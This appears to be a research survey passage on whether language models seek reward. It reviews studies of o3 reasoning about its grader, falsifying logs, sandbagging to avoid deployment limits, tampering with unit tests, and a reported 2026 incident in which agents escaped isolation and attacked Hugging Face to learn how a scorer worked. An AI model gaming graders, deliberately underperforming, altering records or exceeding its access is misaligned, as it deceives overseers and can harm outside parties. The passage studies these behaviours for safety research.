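The simplest explanation is a learned habit. The training method was a policy gradient, so Turner's account of reward applies. The model wrote a high number, received a high reward, and became more likely to write high numbers. It didn't need to know that the number was its reward. Honest and Selfgrade use the same prompts, so comparing them isolates the effect of linking grade to reward. But neither condition varies what the model believes, so the experiment can't separate a habit from a wish for reward. One way to start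 separating them would be to tell the trained model that someone else now sets its reward and check whether its grades fall.

Africa and Ting warn that decoupling may not be enough for a model with situational awareness. Even if its self-grades don't affect its reward, they may affect whether people trust it, whether a company deploys it, or which of its answers go into later training. A model whose goals included influencing any of these could inflate its grades to do so. They did not test for this, and they used only small models with a very simple way to cheat.

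### Reasoning about the grader during training

Most models can't set their own grade, but they can try to predict it. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of how often an early version of o3 did this during training. The model was a *reasoning model*, which writes out a *chain of thought* before it answers. The study covered part of its reinforcement learning on difficult tasks, before any safety training.

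Schoen and Nitishinskaya counted what they call *metagaming*, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario. For example, a model playing a factory's record-keeper is metagaming if it reasons about which keywords the scoring program looks for. The reasoning counts even if it is wrong, and even if it doesn't establish whether the model is in training, in a test or in use.

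Metagaming rose during training in tests of both alignment and engineering skill. On a narrower measure, the model remarked that its alignment was being tested in 20.6 per cent of alignment tests, up from 2 per cent, although it had not trained on such tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise in metagaming, because in a test where the model could falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the model's reasoning stayed roughly constant. The model also searched its surroundings for a grader more often.

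Successful cheating remained very rare throughout training. In a test that tempted the model to falsify a survey, it misbehaved about as often at the end of training as at the start, even though it had come to reason more about reward and oversight.

A model can think about its grader without acting for that reason, so counting such thoughts doesn't measure motives. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses an AI judge to separate the two. After a user claims to be one of the model's graders, the judge reads the model's reasoning and records whether it mentions the grader, whether it gives the grader as a reason to answer, and whether it suspects a test. Only the second bears directly on why the model acts.

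One of OpenAI's comparisons bears more directly on the model's motive. It used a question-and-answer test in which the model learned that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and a variant in which scoring below the threshold would block it. Reasoning about being evaluated increased over training only in the original version, where the model had a reason to underperform. In the finished o3, 54.5 per cent of samples from the original test contained metagaming, up from 23.5 per cent at the end of the training under study, and misconduct had risen from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the finished model was at least partly motivated by the consequences for its deployment or abilities.

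This looks like an instrumental choice, since a model that only wanted a high test score would have answered correctly. But the model might have guessed that a hidden grader wanted it to stay below the threshold. In a transcript excerpt from the forum discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, the model reasons that answering correctly would mean failing, which fits the second explanation. A commenter in the same discussion compares turning such a trace into one coherent story to "reading tea leaves", and instead sees the trace as a search that goes back and forth, whose final state a reader may not be able to put into a sentence.

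*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a forum post, questioned whether the published transcripts showed metagaming at all. A commenter pointed out in reply that OpenAI had not called metagaming harmful in itself. OpenAI is concerned that a model could use such reasoning to get around training or monitoring.

Later training reduced metagaming much more in one test than in another. Between the end of capabilities training and the released o3, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent in the log test, but only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent in a test with an impossible coding task. Falsification in the log test fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about the grader. Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of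 internal coding conversations and about 0.03 per cent of a sample of ChatGPT's replies, though the two samples came from different models.

### Following a hint about reward

A follow-up post, *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, reduces the conflict to a choice between odd and even numbers. The model's instructions call for one answer, but a hint in the prompt indicates that a different answer would earn reward. Following the hint counts as gaming. The checkpoint (saved copy of the model) from late in capabilities training gamed more often than the early checkpoint or the finished o3.

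The researchers tested other explanations for this behavior. The late checkpoint still followed the hint when they renamed the reward field, so it wasn't reacting to one word. It also followed the hint when they wrote it in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable, which the model decoded by reasoning alone. It sometimes followed the hint even after they told it, with increasing emphasis, that they didn't want it to. Confusion is therefore unlikely to explain all of the cases.

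They also added the threat of an audit. The late checkpoint became somewhat more careful, but it sometimes gamed even when the audit was almost certain. When the prompt said that people would read its reasoning every time it followed the hint, it sometimes concluded that the threat was a bluff. A high chance of detection also deters the diamond robot, but only if the robot believes the stated probability.

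In the comments, one reader took this openness as evidence that the model sought reward for its own sake. The reader argued that a model with long-term plans would hide its interest in reward, because developers can easily detect and remove such crude gaming. One of the researchers disagreed, saying that at that stage no training had given the model a reason to look well behaved, and that this much misbehaviour rarely leads a company to retrain a model or delay its release. A model with long-term aims might therefore lose nothing by taking the reward. It might also have learned to seek reward as a rule of thumb, without considering its long-term aims each time.

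Researchers would normally try to settle this by giving the model a chance to reveal its motive when honesty would put it at a disadvantage. The same researcher reported that almost any such question led the model to reason at length about what the questioner really wanted, and that this reasoning could be interpreted in nearly any way. The researcher concluded that "we can't tell what it is", referring to the model's motive.

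### Changing what the model believes about its grader

Researchers can investigate why a model acts as it does by changing its beliefs and seeing whether its actions change accordingly, instead of asking it. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this by training two copies of a model on made-up documents. In the first copy's documents, OpenAI's grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The difference between the two copies' use of single quotation marks shows whose preference the model follows.

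The documents describe only what the grader and the leadership like, not how an AI behaves. This avoids a weakness in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, whose documents also described Claude's character. It also matters that the two parties have opposite preferences, because when documents described only one party, models tended to infer that everyone else shared its taste.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on models they had each trained to please one of three parties: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to that model's weak training. It could also mean that the method is biased towards the grader, which would distort a single measurement more than a comparison between two stages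 of training.

They found the upward trend in o3 by applying the method to four checkpoints of its capabilities training. On average across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence relative to each other party grew, while the balance among users, the leadership and a fictional EU law stayed flat or changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short programming problems and on a test involving a broken promise, but the evidence was mixed on two of the other main tests.

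The promise test concerns more than style. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but then turns out to need the tool to finish the task.

| What the documents describe | Early checkpoint breaks its promise | Late checkpoint breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and the leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and the leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

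The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. A developer who saw only the 9 per cent rate might think the model honest, although its honesty depended on a belief about grading. A second test, about falsified reports, showed a similar pattern.

Both copies started from the same checkpoint, so a fixed habit of finishing tasks can't explain the difference between 87 and 9 per cent. The design can therefore distinguish such a habit from behaviour that depends on beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish a terminal motive from an instrumental one, because either would lead a model to do what it believes the grader rewards.

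The method also wouldn't rule out the broader habit, which *Physics of RL* describes, of working out what the grader rewards. A model with that habit would look like one that seeks reward until it faced a situation the habit didn't cover, such as a chance to take over the grader. Its choice between two kinds of quotation mark is weak evidence of what it would do then.

Redwood Research had already trained two other models on coding tasks scored by unit tests (small programs that check the code), and both had learned to tamper by editing the test files. This corresponds to the robot's plan Program. On short Python problems, the grader's effect on one style choice averaged 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that edited its tests. In Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned the test files, so gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned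 more than how to edit tests. Kimi K2.5's smaller rise shows that a model can learn the same kind of cheating while paying far less general attention to the grader.

All of these results depend on the documents having changed only the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their recipe many times before it worked reliably, so a null result on a new model would mean little. They also studied only one production training run, mostly on short tasks. A capable model may also recognise a conflict between a grader's preferences and a user's as a test. GPT-5.5 did so when a prompt made this conflict explicit, and it wrote the code the way the user preferred.

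### Graders that the model does not mention

A model can take actions aimed at its grader without mentioning the grader in its chain of thought. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took an action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent.

Højmark and colleagues also summarise findings from system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes with its models. Early in training, Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes speculated about what a grader would check and adapted its answer. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. The model may therefore represent a grader without mentioning it, but this finding doesn't show what goals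 the model has in relation to the grader. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum analysis, adds that the evaluators came largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

The card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a more deliberate act. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a solution it had made worse on purpose because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A habit of getting the highest possible score would not produce this. The model gave up some of its score to lower the risk of discovery, so it was treating the score as part of a plan. It is unclear from its reasoning whether it wanted to keep a good grade or to avoid the possible consequences of getting caught.

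The nearest language-model equivalent to finding and neutralising the robot's concept of its grade comes from Claude Fable 5. Linear probes showed that the model's internal state differed between training environments that were easier and harder to exploit, and this difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers pushed the internal state away from the representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation did influence behaviour. The fall in reward alone doesn't show whether the model lost only its ability to exploit the grader or also some of its ability to meet the grader's legitimate requirements.

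Another passage of the same card suggests habit as an explanation. As quoted in a comment under *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?*, it links the use of bugs and exploits partly to the difficulty of telling training environments from real use. The commenter concludes that Claude had accidentally learned to use unintended strategies in faulty environments. Such a model might keep exploiting bugs for users who never grade it, because their tasks look like its training. A reward-seeking model would act differently if it knew that nobody was grading it, but it often can't be sure of that.

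### How often models tamper

Early studies, including *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Carson Denison and colleagues, 2024), found that language models rarely tampered with their reward. Hu and colleagues later recorded tiny rates, but their model had little practice in cheating.

Practice at exploiting a grader can also lead to wider misconduct, according to 2025 work by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues that Højmark and colleagues cite. OpenAI ran some of the same tests on o3 during its capabilities training and found no such misconduct, although o3 was reasoning more and more about reward. These results suggest that being rewarded for exploiting a grader affects a model differently than thinking about one does.

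More recent models have interfered with evaluations without researchers deliberately training them to do so. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to uncover information about hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. These results don't form a single trend because the tasks and definitions differ, but tampering is no longer limited to fractions of a per cent in an artificial test.

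### The July 2026 incident

The largest known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on a benchmark of computer security tasks. Many of the agents received tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark, and they began to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

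METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the main purpose of the attack seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing answers. The agents already had answers that would have passed, but they believed the scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject an answer they had obtained improperly. This belief led them to spend days on the attack and break into another company's systems, although OpenAI had not included that check.

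The earlier calculation about detection helps explain why faulty tasks were so dangerous. Honest work earns nothing on an impossible task, so any chance of success makes tampering worth trying. Giving agents some credit for correctly reporting a broken task would have let them earn something honestly, though the calculation doesn't guarantee that they would have chosen to report it.

The agents considered several of the options the diamond robot had. Some tried to interfere with the scoring, as in Program. Others tried to alter the record of their actions, which resembles Camera because it would give a working scorer false input. METR found small alterations in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. When the agents explained why they wanted to alter the record, they wrote about deceiving the automated scorer, not people. They had found no general way to get past the scorer by July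 13, when the investigation period ended.

The agents clearly wanted to learn about the scorer as a means of passing. It is much less clear whether they wanted to pass for its own sake. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which would be odd if they wanted only their own reward. But other agents often recruited those with little budget left, and one appeal told the recipient that it had no score left to lose, so the recruits may have given up little. METR also found that agents joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers, even though they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical.

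A habit learned in training could explain some of the same behaviour. According to METR, OpenAI had described agents using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, but METR did not investigate how training had produced the agents' conduct. METR also couldn't question the internal model that was mainly responsible. It had the model's transcripts but couldn't rerun the model on a broken task with a different scorer, or with no scorer, to see whether it would still try to cheat.
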